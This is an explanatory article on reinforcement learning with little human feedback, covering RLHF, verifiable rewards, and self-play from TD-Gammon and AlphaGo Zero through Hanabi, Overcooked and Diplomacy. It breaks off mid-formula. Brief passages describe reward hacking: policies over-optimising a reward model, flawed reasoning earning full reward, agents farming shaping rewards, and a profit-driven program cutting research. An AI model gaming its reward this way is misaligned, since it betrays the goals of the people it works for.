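# Reinforcement learning with little human feedback: whether it can take AI beyond human data, and the limits of self-play outside games

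## What does learning with little human feedback mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score, and changes so that higher-scoring actions become more likely. Its best-known successes are in games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became stronger at Go than any person by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Since 2025, developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have relied more and more on a related kind of training, in which the model attempts mathematics or programming problems and another program marks the results. They hope that a model trained this way can learn things that its human-written training text did not teach it. Whether it does depends partly on what "little human feedback" and "beyond human data" mean, and people use both phrases loosely.

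### Policies, rewards and rollouts

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains the basic terms using a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F by switching a heater on or off. The thermostat earns a *reward* of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose on or off from a temperature reading. The policy starts out more or less random, so the temperature swings, but after many attempts the thermostat learns to heat the room when it is cold. One complete attempt at a task is a *rollout*. The *environment* is the room, which warms and cools at its own rate regardless of what the thermostat has learned.

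The same terms apply to a language model, with some changes. The policy is a neural network that takes a prompt and gives probabilities for what to write. A rollout is usually one prompt and one answer, with a single reward at the end for the whole answer. Unlike the thermostat, which begins knowing nothing, the language model has already learned from an enormous amount of writing before it receives its first reward. Most arguments about going "beyond human data" involve this difference.

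### The stages of making a language model

*Pretraining* comes first. The network processes a huge body of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). The Chinese company DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens to pretrain the model underneath its reasoning system, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Pretraining produces a base (or pretrained) model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but only continues the text it is given. When Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied the right name and then drifted into senators, executive orders and facts about the calendar.

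Next, developers train the model to *imitate worked examples*, which are prompts paired with good answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe most others copied, used about 10,000 of them, mostly written by people. Two years later, the Allen Institute for AI used around a million for its model Tülu 3, most of them generated by other language models.

Then comes *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. For InstructGPT they did this on about 33,000 prompts. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. In the usual version it gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

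1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so that equal scores mean even odds and a lead of one point means about 73%. From then on the language model trains against the reward model, which can score any number of answers without anyone reading them. Since the scores only stand in for human preference, a policy that chases them too hard ends up with answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

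*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that compares a final answer with a key, runs code against tests, or checks a proof. The model attempts a problem several times, training makes the correct attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats. Tülu 3's training ended with a small RLVR run on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek made RLVR central to training DeepSeek-R1, but by Lambert's figures the reinforcement learning took only 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model. He notes that this share has since grown quickly across the industry. Because a verifier is harder to exploit than a reward model, many developers have also dropped the penalty for drifting from the pretrained model, so the policy can change more during training.

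### Four things that people supply

Over these stages people contribute four different things, and "human feedback" properly names just one of them:

- text to imitate, meaning the web pages and books of pretraining and any worked examples;
- judgments of the model's own outputs;
- problems, together with their answers;
- checkers and environments, such as answer-matching programs, test runners, the rules of a game or a simulated room.

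One mathematics problem, which *DeepSeek-R1* reproduces among its training examples, is enough to distinguish them. Let a₁, …, aₙ be positive numbers that add up to 17, and let Sₙ be the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k−1)² + aₖ²) for k from 1 to n. The task is to find the only n for which Sₙ is a whole number.

Each term is the long side of a right-angled triangle with legs aₖ and 2k−1. These long sides, laid end to end, make a path that goes 17 across and 1 + 3 + … + (2n−1) = n² up. The shortest such path is a straight line, so Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289). If this equals a whole number m, then (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. Since 289 is 17², the only way to write it as a product of two different whole numbers is 1 × 289, which gives n² = 144 and n = 12.

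Under RLHF, a person might read two attempts at this problem and choose between them, which takes some mathematical skill and means a well-presented wrong solution can win. Under RLVR, a program checks whether the number the model has put in a box at the end is 12, and nobody reads the attempt. An attempt that reaches 12 through faulty reasoning therefore gets the same reward for its answer as a sound one. RLVR removes the human judgments of outputs, but people still had to compose the problem, work out the answer and write the program that checks it. The model also needs pretraining to produce a plausible attempt in the first place. DeepSeek's researchers note that the pretraining text held a large amount of mathematics and code, which equips the model to generate candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

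DeepSeek went further with an experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which skipped both the worked examples and the judgments. People had still written nearly all of the 14.8 trillion tokens it was pretrained on, although the company found that some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models.

People also make a significant contribution to RLVR by supplying problems with answers, and in effect it draws on decades of work by people who set exams. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's result, describes the training set of one attempt, Open-Reasoner-Zero. Most of the set's 129,000 items were cleaned up from an existing mathematics collection, and the rest came from sources that include AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

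The term "human feedback" can also mislead in the opposite direction, because training that looks like RLHF may use few fresh human judgments. To teach the released DeepSeek-R1 to be helpful, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, but another of its own models compared the answers, judging each pair four times. A "pure" RLVR run may use no fresh human judgments and still depend on a hundred thousand answers that people worked out.

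### A ladder for who supplies what

Dividing training methods into those with and without human feedback is too coarse. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) place methods on a five-level scale based on where the rewards come from and who decides on the tasks and environments.

- **L0.** People supply a target for every training item: an answer, a preference or a judgment.
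- **L1.** People's criteria go into a reusable evaluator, such as a reward model or a written marking scheme that another language model applies.
- **L2.** Rewards come mainly from somewhere other than human judgment, for instance from the outcome of a game, the result of running a program, or agreement among the model's own answers. Tasks still come from outside.
- **L3.** The tasks, their order or the environments also arise during training. People set broad goals and limits.
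- **L4.** Rewards, tasks and the policy all develop together in a continuing loop, and people confine themselves to stating intentions, setting safety limits and auditing.

The levels classify sources of supervision, so one training process can span several. RLHF spans L0 and L1 because the comparisons people make are L0 and the reward model built from them is L1. An answer key also belongs at L0. Marking against the key is automatic, but each new problem needs its own answer, so the human effort grows with the number of problems, just as it does when people judge outputs. On this reading, the mathematics problem above is at L0 even though no person marks attempts at it. This placement is a little awkward, because Yang and colleagues also list "available references" among the sources of reward at L2, and they accept that the boundaries are not sharp. Their working test is how many cases one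 piece of human effort can cover, from a single problem for a written answer to any number of games for the rules of Go.

Yang and colleagues caution that the ladder records who has to keep supplying things while a system learns, not how capable, reliable or well-behaved the resulting system is, or how much human knowledge went into building it. Lambert's thermostat, rewarded by the temperature of the room, would arguably sit at L2, two levels above a language model trained on competition mathematics. Each higher level also brings its own problems. Rewards based on agreement can entrench a mistake that all the model's answers share, and tasks generated during training can be invalid, too easy or too hard.

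### Three meanings of "beyond human data"

The ladder describes what goes into training, while "beyond human data" is a claim about the results of training and can mean at least three things.

A model can go beyond human data in three senses. After reinforcement learning, it may solve problems that the pretrained model, which learned only from text, could not solve in any practical number of attempts. It may do a task better than the people who produced the data. Or it may discover something nobody knew, such as the first proof of a theorem.

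A model can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. A small model that learns long division from an answer key has improved on its pretrained self but hasn't surpassed anyone else. A pretrained model that has read the work of doctors, lawyers and programmers might beat each of them on a broad enough quiz before any reinforcement learning. A pretrained model could also, in principle, produce a new proof if someone sampled enough rollouts and had a way to recognize it.

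Any comparison with the pretrained model has to specify a number of attempts. A language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce a correct answer to almost any problem. Researchers use four terms to account for this.

*Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k rollouts is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a given problem on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, that chance is 1% for one try, 63% for 100 tries and over 99.9% for 1,000 tries.

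*Coverage* is the set of problems that a model solves at least once within a stated number of rollouts. Two models with the same pass@k can cover different problems, so comparing their coverage may reveal losses that don't show up in pass@k.

*Sharpening* makes answers that the model could already produce more likely. If it raises the chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) from 1% to 60%, the chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts (pass@1000) barely changes, because it was already nearly 100%. The higher pass@1 is a huge improvement for someone using the model, but sharpening does not expand the set of problems the model can solve.

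*Expansion* means solving problems that the earlier model did not solve within the same large number of rollouts. For example, training might raise p from one in a million, where a thousand tries almost always fail, to one in ten. The line between sharpening and expansion depends on k, since the earlier model would very probably have solved the same problem in ten million tries.

The answer probably differs for each meaning. Going beyond the pretrained model may be difficult because RLVR learns from the model's own rollouts, and as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, a problem with no correct rollout offers nothing to reinforce. The model therefore learns least from the problems that would extend it most. In the experiments of *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), models trained with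 RLVR stayed within the bounds of their pretrained versions. This fits what Lambert calls the elicitation view, that later training mostly draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining. He thinks this view probably holds for lighter training recipes but less well for the compute-heavy ones that leading developers now use.

Whether a model can surpass people depends more on how its answers are checked than on where its training starts. A verifier rewards a correct answer whether or not any person could have reached it, so human skill sets no obvious ceiling. DeepSeek's researchers expect machines to surpass people at any task that a verifier can evaluate, and they regard tasks without a dependable reward, such as writing, as an open problem. It also matters which people the model is compared with, since it may beat the average entrant in a mathematics competition on problems whose answers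 the organisers already knew.

An answer key can reward the number 12 only because somebody had already found it, so finding something new requires a checker that can verify results that aren't already known. Some verifiers can do this. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, recalls that his group first meant to call the method reinforcement learning with *ground truth* rewards. "Verifiable" is the broader word, since many different programs can pass the same tests, including programs nobody has written yet. A proof checker can likewise accept a new proof. It doesn't check whether the theorem was already in the literature or whether anyone should care about it, so people still have to judge both.

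## How did game programs surpass people without human game records?

The rules of a board game determine who won any finished game, even one unlike any that people have played. A program can therefore play against itself and learn from the results without a person judging its moves. Researchers took about 25 years to get from the first striking success of this idea, in backgammon, to programs that beat everyone at Go and chess, gradually removing human help along the way.

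### TD-Gammon and the expert games

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built a neural network that learned backgammon by playing both sides. The network took a board position and estimated how likely each outcome was (Tesauro, 1995, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*). After each dice roll it scored all the legal moves and played the one with the best score. Training then nudged the estimate for each position towards the estimate for the next one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. The network started with random weights, so its early games often lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, while games between people usually last 50 or 60.

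Tesauro had already written Neurogammon, a program that learned from recorded expert games and used hand-made *features*, numbers that encode concepts experts care about. TD-Gammon learned without expert games, and at first its only input was the number of checkers at each location. After 200,000 games against itself, it played about as well as Neurogammon, at a strong intermediate level.

Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features to TD-Gammon, which overtook every earlier backgammon program. In 1991 it lost 13 points over 51 games against three of the world's best players. A later version lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. TD-Gammon learned without expert games but still used expert concepts, as well as a 1970s formula for deciding when to double the stakes. It eventually played about as well as the best people overall, though Kit Woolsey,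 one of the top-ranked players, thought it judged complex positions far better than he did.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

Go was harder. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found rules of thumb that worked well for it, so programs had to learn from databases of games or from self-play. DeepMind's AlphaGo used both, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. One network first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by reinforcement learning. A second network learned to predict the winner of games the first played against itself. During a game, a search program used both networks to look ahead and also played out quick simulated games to the end. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

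DeepMind then tried to do without human games, partly because human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). AlphaGo Zero started from random play, with no expert moves to imitate, no hand-made features and no quick simulated games.

The program still relied on some human knowledge. Its designers gave it rules for which moves are legal, how each move changes the board and how to score a finished game. They shaped the network's input like the 19 × 19 board and used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected. They also borrowed the network's design from image recognition.

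### One round of AlphaGo Zero's training

AlphaGo Zero has a single network, which does the jobs of both the earlier ones. It learns by repeating this cycle:

1. The network reads the position, including the last few moves, and produces two things: a probability p for each possible move, called the *prior*, and a value v between −1 and 1, which estimates whether the player to move will lose or win.
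2. A *Monte Carlo tree search* examines what might happen next. It runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that new position, and the search adds the result to the running average for every move along the line.
3. The program plays a move according to how often the search visited each one. For the first 30 moves of a game it picks at random in proportion to the visits, to get some variety, and after that it takes the most visited move. It also adds some random noise to the priors, so that every move has a chance of a trial.
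4. When the game ends, the rules give the winner. The program labels each position in the game with z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
5. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to the search's visit shares, written π, and v moves closer to z.
6. The updated network plays 400 games against the best version so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and plays the next 25,000 self-play games.

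Training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. The middle term, summed over all moves a, is smallest when the network's priors equal the visit shares. The last term slightly penalises large network weights θ, which discourages the network from memorising particular games.

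During each simulation, the search picks the move with the highest total of two numbers. One is Q, the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to so far. The other is a bonus equal to a constant times p × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move), where p is the probability that the network gives the move. The bonus is large for moves that have a high p and few visits, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move.

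Here is an invented example with three legal moves, 800 simulations and the constant set to 1:

| Move | Prior p | Average evaluation Q | Bonus | Visits | Target π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.070 | 200 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.155 | 0.015 | 560 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.032 | 0.138 | 40 | 0.05 |

The network initially gives A the highest prior, so A gets most of the early visits. But the positions after B turn out slightly better, so the search keeps returning to B until B's bonus has shrunk enough to make all three totals equal, at 0.17. (In a real search they would only be roughly equal.) B's lead of 0.055 in average evaluation turns its prior of 0.3 into a target of 0.7.

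The middle term of the loss is 1.10 for the old priors and would be 0.75 if the network matched the targets exactly. Suppose the network had given the position a value v of 0.2, a slight advantage, and the player went on to lose. The first term is then (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training pushes v down. That may be a mistake in this case, since a player can lose from a good position, but such errors tend to average out over millions of games.

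### Why the search keeps improving on the network

A network's prior, the probability it assigns to each move, comes from evaluating the current position once. The search applies the same network to hundreds of later positions. By then a threatened capture may have happened, or the game may be over and the rules can score it exactly. If a move with a high prior loses a group of stones five moves later, its average value falls and the search uses its remaining simulations on other moves. The visit counts therefore usually favour better moves than the priors did, and the network is trained to match those counts.

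Once the network can pick, without searching, a move that previously took 1,600 simulations to find, the next search starts from better guesses. It spends fewer simulations on bad moves and evaluates positions more accurately, so it produces an even better training target. The game results tie the value estimates to who won. Without them, the network and the search could produce matching estimates that are both wrong.

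*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) calls the general form of this pattern *expert iteration*. A slow planner works out a better decision for one situation at a time, and a fast apprentice learns to apply those improvements in other situations.

Search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. With five seconds of search per move, the fully trained program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network alone, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, rated 3,055. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 75% of games, and a gap of 2,130 points implies that the network alone would win fewer than one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet training had made the network alone almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui (3,144), which searched using 176 graphics processors.

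### Results against earlier versions and human data

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself, more than a person playing ten games a day could play in 1,300 years. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, Silver and colleagues matched the two under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0.

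A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, used the same training algorithm but started from human games and kept the hand-made features and quick simulated games. The result shows that a program can play this well without human games, but not how much human games held Master back, because the two programs differed in several ways.

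The researchers made a cleaner comparison by training a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves in a database of human games. This network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. Although it played better, AlphaGo Zero predicted 49.0% of professional moves after three days, against 54.3% for the human-trained network.

It is less clear which network better predicted the winners of professional games. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network did, but the paper lists a lower error for AlphaGo Zero (0.177) than for the human-trained network (0.207).

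### AlphaZero and MuZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The new program, AlphaZero, dropped the 400-game test for new versions. It also stopped using rotations and reflections of the board, which don't work in chess because pawns only move forward. It used essentially the same settings for every game, but it still had the rules, board-shaped inputs, a limit on game length, and noise scaled to the typical number of legal moves.

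| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins–draws–losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28–72–0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90–2–8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60–0–40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs built with a lot of human expertise. Stockfish's hand-made evaluation covered factors such as king safety and pawn structure. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, but AlphaZero made up for this by using its network to concentrate on promising moves. Its search also averages many evaluations, so errors tend to cancel out, whereas the usual chess search can carry a single large error back to the move it chooses.

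The short training times are a little misleading, because DeepMind used 5,000 of its specialised chips to generate the games. The Go result is also against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, not the stronger 40-day version.

The next human input to be removed was the game rules used in the search. AlphaZero used them to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal replies and recognise the end of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces these rules with a learned network. The network turns the current position into a list of numbers and updates them for each imagined move. Training only requires that the numbers lead to good predictions of the next move, the eventual winner and any points scored along the way, so they don't have to describe a board.

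MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a new record average score across 57 Atari video games, where there is no opponent. MuZero learned from real games played to the end, in which it was given the legal moves on its turn and the final result. The common description of it as learning without the rules applies only to the moves it imagined.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how much search contributes to learning. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, they replaced MuZero's training method with a standard one that doesn't use search, keeping the network size and amount of training the same. The new version learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. They also trained versions with different amounts of search per move, then tested them all with the same amount. The versions trained with more search had improved faster. Even six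 simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, were enough for effective learning.

### What people learned from the programs

The clearest case of a program changing how people play is in backgammon. For 30 years nearly all experts had played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by "slotting", moving a checker to a valuable point and risking that the opponent would hit it. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two back checkers higher. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which the program played out both options to the end many times with different dice rolls, and splitting came out ahead. Because the program was testing its own idea, this was weak evidence by itself. But a few top players tried splitting and won tournaments with it, and by 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared from competition, according to Tesauro.

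AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professional Go players use, and eventually came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. It learned ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, much later in its training than more sophisticated ideas.

AlphaZero's chess partly confirmed human knowledge, since it discovered the 12 most popular human openings on its own and played them often during training. It also beat Stockfish in 100-game matches from each of these openings.

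## Which features of games make self-play work, and where does it fail?

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with essentially the same settings, so its success must depend on features those games share. These features are easy to overlook because nearly every board game has them, but much paid work lacks several of them.

### What Go supplies

A game of Go ends, and the rules determine who won. AlphaGo Zero depended on this because the result was the only part of its training that did not come from its own estimates. When a task has no definite end, a designer has to choose when to stop and judge progress. A program running a company could raise this quarter's profit by cancelling research, and rewarding it for profit at the end of the quarter would teach it to do so.

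The score in Go is also exact, and it measures what the players want. In other tasks the real goal can be hard to measure, or so hard to reach by chance that a beginner never earns a reward. Designers then often add rewards for progress. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they serve. Each soup takes three onions, 20 time steps of cooking and a dish. The researchers gave their programs small extra rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in the pot, and phased these out during training. If they had kept the extra rewards, the programs might have learned to collect them at the expense of serving soup.

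A computer can simulate Go exactly with very little computation, so AlphaGo Zero could search ahead before every move and still play millions of games in three days. Most real activities have no such simulator, and a policy trained in an approximate one can come to rely on the simulator's errors.

Losing at Go does no harm. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, so it lost as many games as it won, and it began by playing random moves. A self-driving car cannot learn this way on public roads, and a chemist uses up time and materials on every failed reaction. When failure is dangerous or wasteful, a learner has to stay close to behaviour that people already know to be safe, which leaves it less room to discover anything new.

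Finally, a copy of the learner is always an opponent of the right strength. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) use Elo ratings to explain why this matters in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. A small gain in skill changes the learner's chance of winning, p, in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 against an equal opponent but about 0.01 against one rated 800 points lower, which the learner beats about 99% of the time. The learner therefore gets roughly 25 times less signal from the same improvement. An opponent that is far too strong is equally uninformative, because the learner loses whatever it does. According to Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *SPADE*, fixed sets of training tasks for language models have a similar weakness, because a model stops improving once it has exhausted them.

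### What the theory guarantees

Chess and Go are also *two-player zero-sum games*, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A strong game theory result about these games uses the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. A strategy can include chance, such as choosing rock, paper or scissors with equal probability.

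In a two-player zero-sum game that treats both players alike, players who use the same strategy have equal average scores. Those scores must add up to zero, so each is zero. If the shared strategy is an equilibrium, an opponent can't average more than zero by switching to another, so a player who keeps to it doesn't lose on average. Chess gives White the first move, but two opponents can even this out by playing once with each colour.

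Suitable forms of self-play approach such an equilibrium. In principle, they can solve any finite two-player zero-sum game with enough computing power and memory, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. This helps to explain how a program that has never played a person can beat people. In a small game described by Carroll and colleagues, the program chooses a branch that earns it 3 points against a perfect opponent and 7 if a person makes a mistake. Because the program plans for a perfect opponent, human errors can only help it.

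A strategy with this guarantee may not win as much as possible. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random will break even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, although playing paper would win every time.

### Cycling, and how past opponents help

Some forms of self-play do not approach an equilibrium. Suppose a program starts by playing rock, and each new version learns only to beat the latest one. The second version plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Every version beats the one before it, yet the program has made no progress. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that ordinary self-play assumes the game is *transitive*, meaning a version that beats the previous one also beats all the earlier ones.

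One remedy, *fictitious play* (1951), has the learner respond to all its past choices instead of only the latest one. In the following calculation, the learner starts with rock, then always makes the choice that would score best against its own past choices, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. If two choices tie, it repeats its last choice.

| Rounds so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Most an opponent can win per game |
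|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 19 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 28 | 15 | 21 | 0.11 |
| 976 | 325 | 351 | 300 | 0.03 |

The last column assumes that the opponent knows the proportions and makes the best reply to them. The learner never stops cycling, and its runs of the same choice get longer. The proportions of everything it has played approach a third each, but its latest choice remains easy to beat. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) traces the study of this setting, in which both sides share one strategy and one learning rule, back to John von Neumann's work of 1928.

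Balduzzi and colleagues tested several such methods on Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player secretly divides 10 coins among three areas and wins by having more coins than the opponent in the most areas. Dividing them 5-5-0 beats 1-4-5, which beats 6-0-4, which beats 5-5-0. Self-play against the latest version did worst. The best method kept a population of programs and trained each of the useful ones against those it already beat or tied with. Training them against the programs they lose to reduces the variety the population needs, because it makes rock more like scissors and paper more like rock.

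If cycles are this easy to find, it is surprising that AlphaGo Zero did so well by playing against its best recent version. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They imagine a game's strategies arranged by strength, with the width at each level showing how many strategies beat each other in cycles. The shape resembles a spinning top because there are few ways to play perfectly or to lose to everyone, but a huge number of mediocre styles that beat one another.

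The middle can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their construction, the players first use stones on separate halves of the board to send each other an identification number, then the player assigned to lose that pairing resigns. This way of playing is artificial, and the proof doesn't show that the top is narrow. The evidence for that comes from experiments on small or simplified versions of real games, with about 1,000 programs sampled per game. Each experiment started with a population of the weakest programs and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest program that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles. Above a critical size, which varied by game, populations reached the best strategies in almost all the experiments.

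On this account, a program that starts high on the spinning top, because it has a good search method or has first imitated people, needs fewer past opponents to keep improving. That would explain why AlphaGo Zero, which used search, could improve without a large population of opponents. This explanation remains a hypothesis for full-sized Go, because nobody can list all the game's strategies.

### When players need each other

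The guarantee depends on the players having opposed interests. Suppose two companies each train a driving program by self-play in a simulated country with no traffic laws. Two approaching cars earn 1 point if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they crash. One program happens to learn to keep left, and the other learns to keep right. Each scores 100% with copies of itself, but the two programs crash every time they meet.

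Neither company's training went wrong, because keeping left and keeping right are both Nash equilibria. If everyone else keeps left, no driver gains by keeping right. But drivers all have to follow the same equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, which can also have several equilibria, they all have the same value, and a player following one loses nothing if the opponent follows another.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A program trained by self-play learns to pull one of the nine and scores 1 point when paired with itself. But two programs from separate training runs match only about one time in nine, so they average 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the better choice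 for strangers because it is the only one that stands out.

*Other-play*, the method Hu and colleagues propose, trains each program with a partner for whom the interchangeable features of the game have been shuffled, so a private agreement on "the third lever" stops working. The designer has to know in advance which features are interchangeable. The method also cannot determine which side of the road to drive on, because neither side stands out. With left and right shuffled, every policy scores 50%, and only information about what other drivers do can raise that score.

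Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and together try to build five stacks of cards for a maximum score of 25. Programs trained by self-play invent private codes. Hinting "blue", for example, might tell a partner to play the leftmost card, as *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes. Hu and colleagues trained 12 programs with each method and compared their scores with themselves and with one another:

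| Training method | Score with itself | Score with other programs trained the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra task, predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the middle column are nearly identical, so a developer who tested each program only with itself would not have noticed the problem. Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game each with a self-play program and one with their best other-play program. The players averaged 9.15 points with the self-play program and lost all their lives in 85% of games, compared with 15.75 points and 45% of games with the other-play program. The self-play program was a favourable choice because it averaged 20.99 with programs that differed from it only in their random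 starting point, but this did not make it good at playing with people. Even the other-play program scored about six points less with people than with other programs of its kind.

### Learning from people in Overcooked

In Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues compared self-play with training that used a little human data. They recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens, and trained a network to imitate these players. Then they used reinforcement learning to train a program to cook alongside this network. Sixty people recruited online each played with one program in all five kitchens. The program trained with the imitation network scored higher than the self-play programs in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two.

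The self-play programs coordinated poorly with human partners. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and stood waiting for its soup while their partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they would go round in only one direction and kept bumping into their partner until the person gave way.

The researchers left out 41 recordings, many of people who mainly got in the program's way. With the uncooperative players included, the advantage over plain self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The imitation was also more random than a self-play partner, so it may have helped partly by exposing the program to more situations. Carroll and colleagues doubt this, because a program trained with several different partners had the same problems as the self-play one.

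Researchers have since tried to get the same benefit by making artificial partners more varied. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a program trained with varied partners still added onions when a person wanted to cook tomato soup, which ruined the person's plan. All of its partners had aimed for the highest score, so none had shown a preference like this. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four programs in the ring-shaped kitchen. One of the programs, CoMeDi, beat the average score that people got with an expert human partner. Human data may therefore be unnecessary in a small kitchen if the artificial partners behave in enough of the ways people do.

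### Diplomacy, where self-play needed people again

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. It is zero-sum overall, but two players can gain together at the expense of the other five, so players must cooperate for a while to do well. In the *no-press* version, players can't talk and must signal their intentions through their moves. Everyone moves at once, and a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders.

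Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA without human data. It became stronger than human players in a popular two-player version of the game, France against Austria. This version has the same map, kinds of orders and winning conditions as the full game, so it isolates the effect of the number of players.

In seven-player games, a program trained on human games did extremely badly when it played with six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also underperformed when it played with six human-trained programs. DORA had most likely learned a workable set of conventions that differed from the human ones. Self-play can still work with more than two players. It has produced very strong programs for six-player poker, where cooperation matters much less.

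The same group then brought human data back. Starting self-play from a network that imitated people helped, but as training went on the program still drifted away from human conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) therefore kept a penalty for departing from human play throughout training. In simplified form, the probability of a move is proportional to

τ × e^(Q/λ),

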